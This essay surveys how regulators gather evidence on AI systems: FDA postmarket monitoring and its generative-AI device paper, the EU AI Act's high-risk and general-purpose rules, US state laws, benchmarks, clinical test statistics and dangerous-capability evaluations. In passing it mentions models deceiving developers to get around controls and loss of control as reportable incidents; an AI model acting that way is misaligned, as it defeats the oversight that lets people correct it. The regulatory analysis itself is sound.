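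Clinical follow-up after sale is more routine in the European Union than in the United States, where the FDA generally has to order or negotiate a study. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker has to plan *post-market clinical follow-up*, the continuing collection of clinical data on a device in normal use, or justify not doing so. One purpose of the follow-up is to identify systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the maker can check whether the device's declared purpose is still right.

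This looks like the better default, at least on paper. But the maker proposes the method of follow-up, which can be anything from a patient registry to a review of published articles and a customer survey. Notified bodies, which are independent but paid by the makers, review the plans for all but the lowest-risk devices. How much European regulators learn therefore depends on how demanding these bodies are.

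### The FDA's doubts about its usual evidence

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. Its request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), acknowledges that makers evaluate many AI devices primarily through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which may provide a baseline but are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

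The agency said that changes over time in clinical practice, patients, data and hospital infrastructure can affect a device's results, as can user behaviour, workflow and new clinical guidelines. It wanted to know which measures hospitals already use at scale, what should trigger a closer look, and how patterns of use change a device's performance over time.

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that more than 100 comments arrived and that patients, medical groups and device makers disagreed. Industry groups opposed monitoring requirements for every device. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that the existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for validation and surveillance. Those rules require companies to investigate complaints, but drift may produce few complaints because a device that has become slightly worse at finding tumours still appears to be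 working.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as large language models. These devices accept open-ended questions, give variable answers and may change when another company updates the underlying model. The paper is not guidance, even in draft. The FDA's page for it states that it is also not a policy proposal or a statement of what makers should submit, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed only years later.

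Few, if any, existing products would be affected. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names one, UpDoc, which the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol, which may explain why the two sources differ.

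The FDA would first place a function on a risk grid. One axis covers what the function does, from giving information that does not direct anyone, such as a heart disease risk score, through advising a specific action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other covers the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department ranks high, though both functions only give advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

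The FDA would judge how directive a response is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The agency would also consider that a chat that begins with general information can become an instruction after several turns. Telling everyone to go to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

Neither axis measures how often the model is wrong. The grid is a usage-based way of setting priorities, much like EASA's levels for aviation. It makes most sense when combined with an error rate. If a device gives a harmful answer with probability e, and users catch a share c of those answers, the chance that one gets through is

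e × (1 − c).

Suppose e is 2%. If doctors catch 90% of the harmful answers, the ones they miss make up 0.2% of all answers. If patients using the same model at home catch only 20%, the figure is 1.6%, eight times as high. (These numbers are invented, and real values of c are hard to find.) This is roughly why the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects to any such presumption in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on the October deadline. It would look at whether the specific output is subject to adequate safeguards before it affects a decision. Outputs for patients do vary widely, from suggesting topics for the next appointment to telling a patient to change a dose tonight.

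The Chamber supports the grid as a tool for managing risk, but not as a new way to classify devices. It wants objective criteria for placing a function on either axis, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around them. According to Covington, the FDA has not yet explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Until it does, two companies could place similar products quite differently on the grid.

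Makers would then benchmark the device without patients. The FDA wants the test to cover the final device as users will encounter it, not the underlying model alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and the user interface can all change how a device performs, so a high score for the underlying model would probably not be enough.

The FDA lists ten elements to test, from which the maker would choose based on the device's intended use and risk. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and indicating uncertainty. Four concern clinical proficiency: medical knowledge, information gathering, calculation and communication. Two check whether performance stays consistent across repeated runs, rephrased questions and different groups of patients. The tenth applies to *agentic* devices, which plan and carry out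 several steps themselves, and includes checking whether the device stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

Makers would set their pass marks in advance, and the graders would be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. Another language model could be the grader if it were also independent of both. The FDA also recognises that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that top scores may have bunched together, and that the cases may not resemble real patients. One possible remedy is for outside organisations to keep test sets secret.

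The agency calls this a "competency-based" approach, inspired by how doctors are trained and licensed. No one can test a chatbot on every possible question, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every possible case. The Chamber dislikes the term because it suggests general competence, and prefers tests of defined tasks. The tasks it gives as examples, such as gathering patient information and recognising when a case needs escalation, are close to items on the FDA's list, so the practical difference may be small. The analogy with doctors has a real weakness, though, because a licensing exam relies partly on the fact that human abilities tend to occur together. A doctor who passes is unlikely to lose track of which patient they are treating, but a model could pass and still fail at something the examiners didn't think to test.

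In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, criticizes the FDA on different grounds, for not discussing how to write design requirements for a product with variable outputs. Lenz notes that makers normally derive a device's pass marks from these requirements. Writing the requirements does seem to come first, because it is hard to say whether 95% is good enough before anyone has defined a correct answer.

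**Confirming performance in clinical conditions.** The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real users, workflows and patients. It describes five ways to assess this, which Innolitics presents in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The limits in the right-hand column follow from the design of each method.

| Form of confirmation | What evaluators do | What they still would not learn |
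|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the device on inputs from past patients | How anyone would respond to its output |
| Shadow deployment | Run it in a live workflow but keep its output out of patient care | How clinicians would use the output |
| Standardised patient interactions | Have trained actors present cases to it | How people who are actually ill describe their symptoms |
| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge its output on real cases | Whether patients end up better off |
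| Prospective study | Follow patients forward in time, sometimes with random assignment | How often rare harms occur, and what changes after the study ends |

Shadow deployment is another name for a silent trial. Of the five methods, only actors and prospective studies always involve a person who talks with the device or can act on its output. A maker could use any of the other three and still know very little about how people use the device. The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency wants advice on how makers should choose and justify a method. The Chamber has asked for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough.

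The choice of comparison may matter as much as the choice of study. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is considering comparing devices with an established clinical reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or typical clinicians in practice. The FDA has also asked whether evaluators should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, including a delayed appointment or none at all. A device that is worse than a cardiologist could still help people who face a three-month wait for one, but it might do harm in a city with plenty of cardiologists by keeping patients away from them. Evaluators would then have to specify the setting as well as the device. The FDA also suggests that they may need to evaluate the person and the AI together.

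The FDA describes three methods for monitoring after release. Makers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a model update. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Automated analyses could look for drift in the patients, the data or the components of the model.

The three methods would catch different problems. A repeated benchmark should reveal that the model has become worse, but not that the patients have changed, because the questions stay the same. Clinicians reading real conversations could spot unanticipated kinds of bad advice, though only if it is fairly common. If one conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous error, reviewers who read 200 a month have about an 18% chance of seeing one in a given month. None of the methods necessarily involves finding out what happened to the patient. That would require linking the conversations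 to medical records, which the hospital usually holds and the maker does not. The FDA has asked how to divide the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

A company that builds a device on another firm's model may not know when that firm has updated the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary confidential file, in which the developer would describe its model to the agency and could promise to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. But the agency recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

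The FDA has also asked whether more monitoring after release could justify "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells the kind of work such a change would require, thinks it could, because makers pay for premarket studies before they have any revenue. The idea is older than generative AI. Lenz recalls that existing FDA guidance allows data from after release to fill some gaps in evidence of effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

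The FDA has become less reluctant in at least one programme, a pilot called TEMPO. According to MedTech Dive, the agency exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. The agency can control who takes part in a pilot, which would be much harder under a general rule.

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

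### What the record contains so far

The FDA's questions would matter less if makers already published good clinical studies of their devices. Lunde (2026), of the University of Bergen, searched for trials and publications on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Lunde took the devices from the agency's database and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then searched for each one in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of studies, and PubMed, an index of medical papers.

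Only 34 devices, or 2.5%, had a link to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Of the studies, 62% were observational, and many had small, homogeneous samples and excluded vulnerable patients. Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and a system of predicates that lets makers do without such trials.

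These numbers cover only the public record. Makers send the FDA test results that they never publish, so a reviewer may have seen a sound study of a device for which Lunde's count found none. The searches could also have missed trials in other countries' registers, or trials that hospitals registered without the product's name. Patient outcomes are also the wrong test for some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, though one could reasonably ask for a mortality trial of software that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans.

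So three is probably too low. But even if the search had missed nine out of ten such evaluations, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of the devices. Doctors and hospitals can consult only the public record anyway, and for nearly all of these devices it doesn't show whether patients benefited.

Recalls show which devices turned out to have faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study whose lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, said that the "vast majority" of recalled AI devices had not gone through clinical trials. That alone does not show that trials would have prevented the recalls, because most AI devices reach the market without a trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference.

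The study also found that publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units, though they apparently make only about 53% of the devices on the market. If so, they had roughly eight times as many recall events per device as private companies. One explanation is that investors push public companies to launch too early. Another is that large companies probably sell more copies of each product, and a fault is more likely to be found when more hospitals use the device. They may also have bigger departments for finding and reporting faults. An absence of recalls may therefore reflect excellent software, few customers or a lack of checking.

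Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. The GAO, the US government's audit office, cites an analysis of ten years of FDA data that potentially linked medical devices to more than 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths. These totals cover everything from surgical masks to pacemakers, and regulators cannot tell from them which devices are dangerous without knowing how much each was used. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Cohen (2025) examined the FDA's main database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

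Part of the trouble is that AI errors, unlike engine shutdowns, can easily go unnoticed. If a tumour the software missed is found a year later, staff may blame the disease or the radiologist who signed the report, without considering the software. Minutes of an FDA advisory committee from November 2024 record a related concern that radiology departments had deployed AI without an adequate way to monitor it.

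ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has expanded its problem reporting network to cover AI. It asks clinicians and hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk, and its staff investigate and share their findings with whoever submitted the report. Because reporters don't have to show that the AI caused the problem, the network could pick up near misses that never reach the FDA. But people will report an incident only if they suspect the software, and ECRI can't calculate a failure rate without data on how often each tool is used.

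## What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act will legally require some of what ECRI asks hospitals to do voluntarily. Companies that make high-risk AI systems will have to collect data on how those systems perform in use and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. American AI laws require much less evidence from use.

### High-risk systems in the EU

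Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. These products include lifts and many medical devices. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services such as credit.

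A system with an Annex III use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6* page, this exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things such as their reliability or performance at work. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies and must document their reasons. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, Wesley Horion, a specialist at the law firm, defends self-assessment as a deliberate choice to reduce paperwork. It probably is, but providers also have an incentive to decide that their own systems are not high-risk, because this saves them a great deal of work.

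How well a system performs has no effect on its class. A CV-sorting program that is nearly always right is classed as high-risk, and so is one that does little better than chance. Performance matters only after the system has been classed as high-risk and the provider has to produce evidence.

Before release, the provider must identify the risks of the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance (Article 9). The system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and be robust and secure (Article 15). The Act gives no figures, so the provider proposes what is appropriate and states the accuracy in the instructions. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An authority can demand the technical documentation later, but no outsider has to read it before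 the system goes on sale.

The provider may also test the system on real cases before release (Article 60). The test needs an approved plan and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this option from Annex III systems to many of the Annex I products. The Act requires designs that people can oversee, but doesn't explicitly require a user study to check that they can. American device regulators are stricter on this point when a user's mistake could cause serious harm.

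After release, the provider must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life (Article 72). Much of the data has to come from deployers, who must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents (Article 26). The provider then has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or 10 if someone has died, or 2 if the incident is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure (Article 73). Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt.

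These rules demand substantial evidence from use, but deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, so a provider that asks hospitals or employers for very little information will probably get very little. The original Act would have required every provider to use the same template for its monitoring plan. The European Union replaced this requirement in 2026 with guidance that includes a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. As a result, data from competing products may be impossible to compare. Article 73 also requires incident reports but not figures on exposure, so European authorities, like the FDA, could have many reports but be unable to calculate a failure rate.

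### General-purpose models in the EU

The other track covers general-purpose models, however they are used. All providers have some duties, mainly to document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which under Article 51 are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Since nobody has an agreed test for that, the Act relies on its threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's total as

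C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is well above the European threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, so the same model could face the heavier duties in the EU but not the equivalent ones in those states.

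A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but the figure leaves out any computation the model does while answering, which can improve the answers considerably. Because compute is only a proxy, a provider can argue that a model over the threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The criteria for designation cover use as well as capability. They include benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model.

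Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. A company that signs the code of practice sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. Afterwards, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

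The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the code also requires a provider to define who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The provider must give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This resembles the safety management systems that airlines run and has a similar purpose, since a worrying test result is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on it.

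### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a store manager job. A recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs, then interviews the top ten.

The company behind the chatbot has evaluated the underlying model, which is over the compute threshold. The code requires the company to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The company may also have looked at discrimination, but probably not at how the model ranks store managers. Even an excellent report on the model could therefore contain nothing that helps the retailer judge whether the ranking is good.

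On the other track, evaluating job candidates is an Annex III use. The retailer cannot rely on the argument that the chatbot only does preparatory work for a human decision, because ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling. If the chatbot is part of a larger recruitment program, splitting up the program won't help either. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission reads components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

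The remaining question is whether the provider *intended* the chatbot for recruitment. On 19 May 2026, the European Commission suggested an answer in paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The system then qualifies as high-risk, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show recruiters using the chatbot.

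Two days later, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this passage changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. The passage is also slightly at odds with the Act's definitions, which separate what the provider specifies from foreseeable misuse. The draft repeats that distinction in paragraph 10, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the provider intended. This is defensible, since a company that sells a product for every use has arguably specified every use. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice might read the definition more narrowly.

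The large model providers objected that almost every general-purpose model would become high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk task. The best available account of this objection comes from an opponent, abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Act's Advisory Forum. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas replies that the objection misreads paragraph 12, arguing that capability alone does not make a system high-risk because a provider can avoid that classification by genuinely excluding high-risk uses. According to abeldantas, providers have shown that they can do this by training their models to refuse to give instructions for making bombs.

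The reply is right about the text, but the comparison with bombs makes exclusion sound easier than it is. A request for bomb-making instructions looks suspicious whoever sends it, but "Which of these two CVs is stronger?" could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or an applicant choosing between drafts, and only the recruiter's use is high-risk. Refusing all three would remove a harmless and popular function, and asking users their purpose would work only if they answered truthfully. Providers could still use in-service monitoring to detect bulk uploads of CVs by business customers, and it seems fair to expect at least that.

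The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. The final text may soften paragraph 12. If it doesn't, national authorities will probably follow the paragraph even though it isn't binding, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

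If the chatbot company excludes recruitment in its contracts, advertising and product, the chatbot is not high-risk when it goes on sale. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The retailer would therefore take on these duties if it repurposed the chatbot for recruitment, and would have to manage the risks, test accuracy, carry out the conformity assessment and monitor the system after release.

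Few retailers could do this well. The original provider normally has to help by supplying technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one, as it has here. The retailer would then be responsible for evidence that it has little means of producing. Article 25 also requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information the provider needs, though it is not obvious how that fits with the exemption. A shop on the chatbot's standard business plan could not negotiate such an agreement anyway.

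It is also unclear what counts as modifying the purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the chatbot has surely done so. A recruiter who pastes CVs into the chatbot without telling the legal department has changed its use, but not the product or its documents. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The recruiter is a deployer, but could quickly take on the duties of another group if pasting in CVs counts as modifying the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

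The same ranking can therefore have very different evidence behind it, depending on which company is the provider. The chatbot company has test engineers and thousands of business customers to learn from, while the retailer has one vacancy and 400 CVs. It is fair that the law puts the duty on whoever chose the high-risk use, but that party is often the least able to test the system.

Either way, evidence from use would be incomplete. The retailer learns how the person it hires performs, but not whether the applicant ranked 290th would have been better, so it cannot tell how accurate most of the ranking is. It could at least compare how many men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, reached the interview. A provision of the 2026 regulation explicitly allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data to look for such bias, if strictly necessary, but does not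 require them to look for it.

### A ban that uses both tests

The EU now combines purpose and capability in a single rule. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material. It also breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

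Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, so a provider cannot rely only on tests it ran before release. A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. This is a much cleaner way to deal with general-purpose systems than paragraph 12, because the legislators wrote the capability test into the Act itself and did not have to stretch the meaning of "intended". It helps that the ban concerns a recognisable kind of output, whereas a biased ranking of job applicants looks like any other list.

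### Dates and standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Parliament adopted its position on this regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, according to the regulation's notes. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the dates in the notes are the ones to use. Parliament voted in favour by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

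Systems already on the market get a further concession. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units, and the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change in design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A CV-sorting program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. It would keep the concession even if it became less accurate because applicants had started writing their CVs with AI, since this kind of drift doesn't change the program's design. General-purpose chatbots would probably lose the concession sooner, because their providers change the underlying models so often.

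The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, which covers how a provider manages quality across its work, in October 2026. The rest were still in development that month, so providers still have no official answer on what level of accuracy is appropriate for ranking job applicants.

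For general-purpose models, the Commission hasn't requested standards and instead points companies to the code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption. The duties for these models have nonetheless applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The AI Act therefore currently requires the chatbot's developer to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but does not yet require anyone to show that the model ranks job applicants accurately. Discrimination and data protection laws apply to the ranking, but they mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

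### American rules

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, and its states have mostly chosen one track or the other.

| Rule | What brings a system under it | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Also training compute | Incident reports within 72 hours |
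| Colorado's 2026 law | Use in consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending | No regular analysis of results |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Use in hiring or promotion | A yearly audit of who gets selected |
| Federal access before release | Capability | None announced |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the model, and the report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish its safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These large developers must also regularly send summaries to the state of the risks from using their models inside the company, a use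 that outsiders could hardly observe.

The incidents that developers must report are correspondingly extreme. They include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers would not have to report a chatbot that marked down applicants with foreign names for a year. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, takes much the same approach with a shorter reporting deadline, so regulators will learn little about ordinary use from either law.

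Colorado's 2024 law, by contrast, covered AI systems according to their use. It applied to any system, however simple, that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Deployers would have had to assess the system's impact every year, review whether it was causing discrimination, and tell the state's attorney general if it was. After a significant change to the system, they would also have had to state how far they had used it as its developer intended. That is about as close to a full usage-based assessment as any American AI law has come. But legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that is due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies on telling people about the system, explaining decisions that go against them and offering human review. These rights help individuals, and appeals may expose errors,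 but the law doesn't require anyone to count the errors across all applicants.

New York City has required such a count since 2023, though only for sex, race and ethnicity. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates, an independent auditor must have checked it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is

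(21 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 200) = 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although the city's law sets no pass mark. Auditors normally use records of real decisions, but may use test data if there are too few records. The ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good employees, and a tool that chose at random would usually score well. The law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule the human decision. The retailer's recruiter could avoid the audit by giving the chatbot's ranking slightly less weight than the interview.

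The federal arrangement is based on capability. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

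Thirty days is long enough to test a model for dangerous skills, but only the company and its testers have used the model by then. It is unclear whether the government also wants data from after release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. California's law is public, so developers can read what evidence they must provide under it.

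## Evidence from tests of the system alone

Officials who see a model only before its release depend on tests of the system alone. Evaluators can put the same questions to two models under the same settings, and repeat the test after an update to see what has changed. Nobody relies on the answers given during a test, so a wrong one does no harm. For some abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, waiting for evidence from use would be reckless.

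### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) describes a benchmark that covers aviation knowledge for work such as writing training material, but not for safety-critical functions. Brooker wrote the questions with a small group of people who had worked in air traffic management, ground operations and commercial flying. They drew on airport safety manuals, American regulations and the standards of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The benchmark has 300 multiple-choice questions, each with four or five options and one correct answer.

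Software asks the model each question once, using the provider's default settings, and compares the chosen option with the answer key. The score is the share of matches. On 29 June 2026 the best of 44 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%. Brooker and Hughes compare this with about 95% for human experts, but that figure comes from an informal quiz of a small number of aviation professionals at a conference.

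With only 300 questions, luck matters. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.827 × 0.173 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.022,

so the 95% range for GPT-5.5 runs from about 78% to 87%. The runner-up, GPT-5, got about seven fewer questions right, which is probably too small a difference to show that it knows less about aviation.

The answer key also contained mistakes. On some questions almost every model picked the same "wrong" option, and when Brooker and Hughes checked, that option fitted the regulation better than their own answer did. They corrected two answers and marked a few more for review. Finding errors by looking for questions on which many models disagree with the key takes little effort, but it isn't fully reliable. On a question about where ground staff must place safety cones, the models agreed on common practice, but the manual required something else.

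The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. In the 31 models that Brooker and Hughes analysed by topic, the average error rate was 28% overall, 23% on airport ground operations and 53% on American regulations. (The 53% is probably slightly too high because of the remaining mistakes in the answer key.) Half the questions are about ground operations and only a sixth are about American regulations. If an airline's staff asked only about these two topics, and equally often, the average error rate would be about 38%. A buyer therefore needs to know what its staff will ask before it can learn much from the overall score.

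### A clinical test on past patients

In a retrospective clinical test, evaluators use the records of real patients instead of written questions. They first select the cases and establish who was ill, for instance from biopsies or a year of follow-up. They also set the level of risk at which the model will raise an alert, since choosing it after seeing the results would make the model look more accurate than it is. Then they run the model on each record as it stood at the time, without anything doctors found out later, and compare the patients it flagged with those who were ill.

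Testing the model alone gives two main numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients for whom the model raises an alert, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients for whom it doesn't. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and evaluators test it on 1,000 patients, half of them ill. It raises correct alerts for 450 of the 500 ill patients and false alerts for 25 of the 500 healthy ones, so 450 of its 475 alerts, or about 95%, are correct.

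A hospital then uses the detector on 1,000 patients of whom 2% are ill. It raises 18 correct alerts among the 20 ill patients, but 5% of the other 980 is 49, so it is now right in only 18 of 67 alerts, or about 27%. In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

(sensitivity × π) ÷ (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)),

where π is the share of patients who are ill. The detector is exactly as sensitive and specific as before, but it now has far more healthy people to raise false alerts about.

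Evaluators include so many ill patients in the test because, with only 20, a single extra miss would lower the measured sensitivity by five percentage points. Anyone who knows π for their own hospital can use the formula to correct for the higher proportion of ill patients in the test. Correcting the result is harder if those patients were more obviously ill than the ill patients on an ordinary ward, because the measured sensitivity of 90% is then too high.

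The benefit to patients depends just as much on what staff do with the alerts. If they act on 60% of the correct ones, they help 0.6 × 18 = 10.8, or about 11 of the 20 ill patients. The number would be lower if acting did not always help, or if staff would have noticed some of the illnesses without an alert. A detector that caught all 20 would raise the number to only 12, whereas persuading staff to act on 90% of the existing correct alerts would raise it to about 16.

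A developer with only stored cases will naturally work on the detector, because it can measure the 90% but not the 60%. False alerts can also lead staff to stop responding, so a change that makes the detector more sensitive but less specific could leave patients worse off.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find out whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of how an attacker might proceed and which steps are difficult without help. They then turn the difficult steps into tasks. For hacking, they might ask the model to break into a network built for the test. Where the real task would be dangerous, as with making a pathogen, they have to use a substitute, such as questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure.

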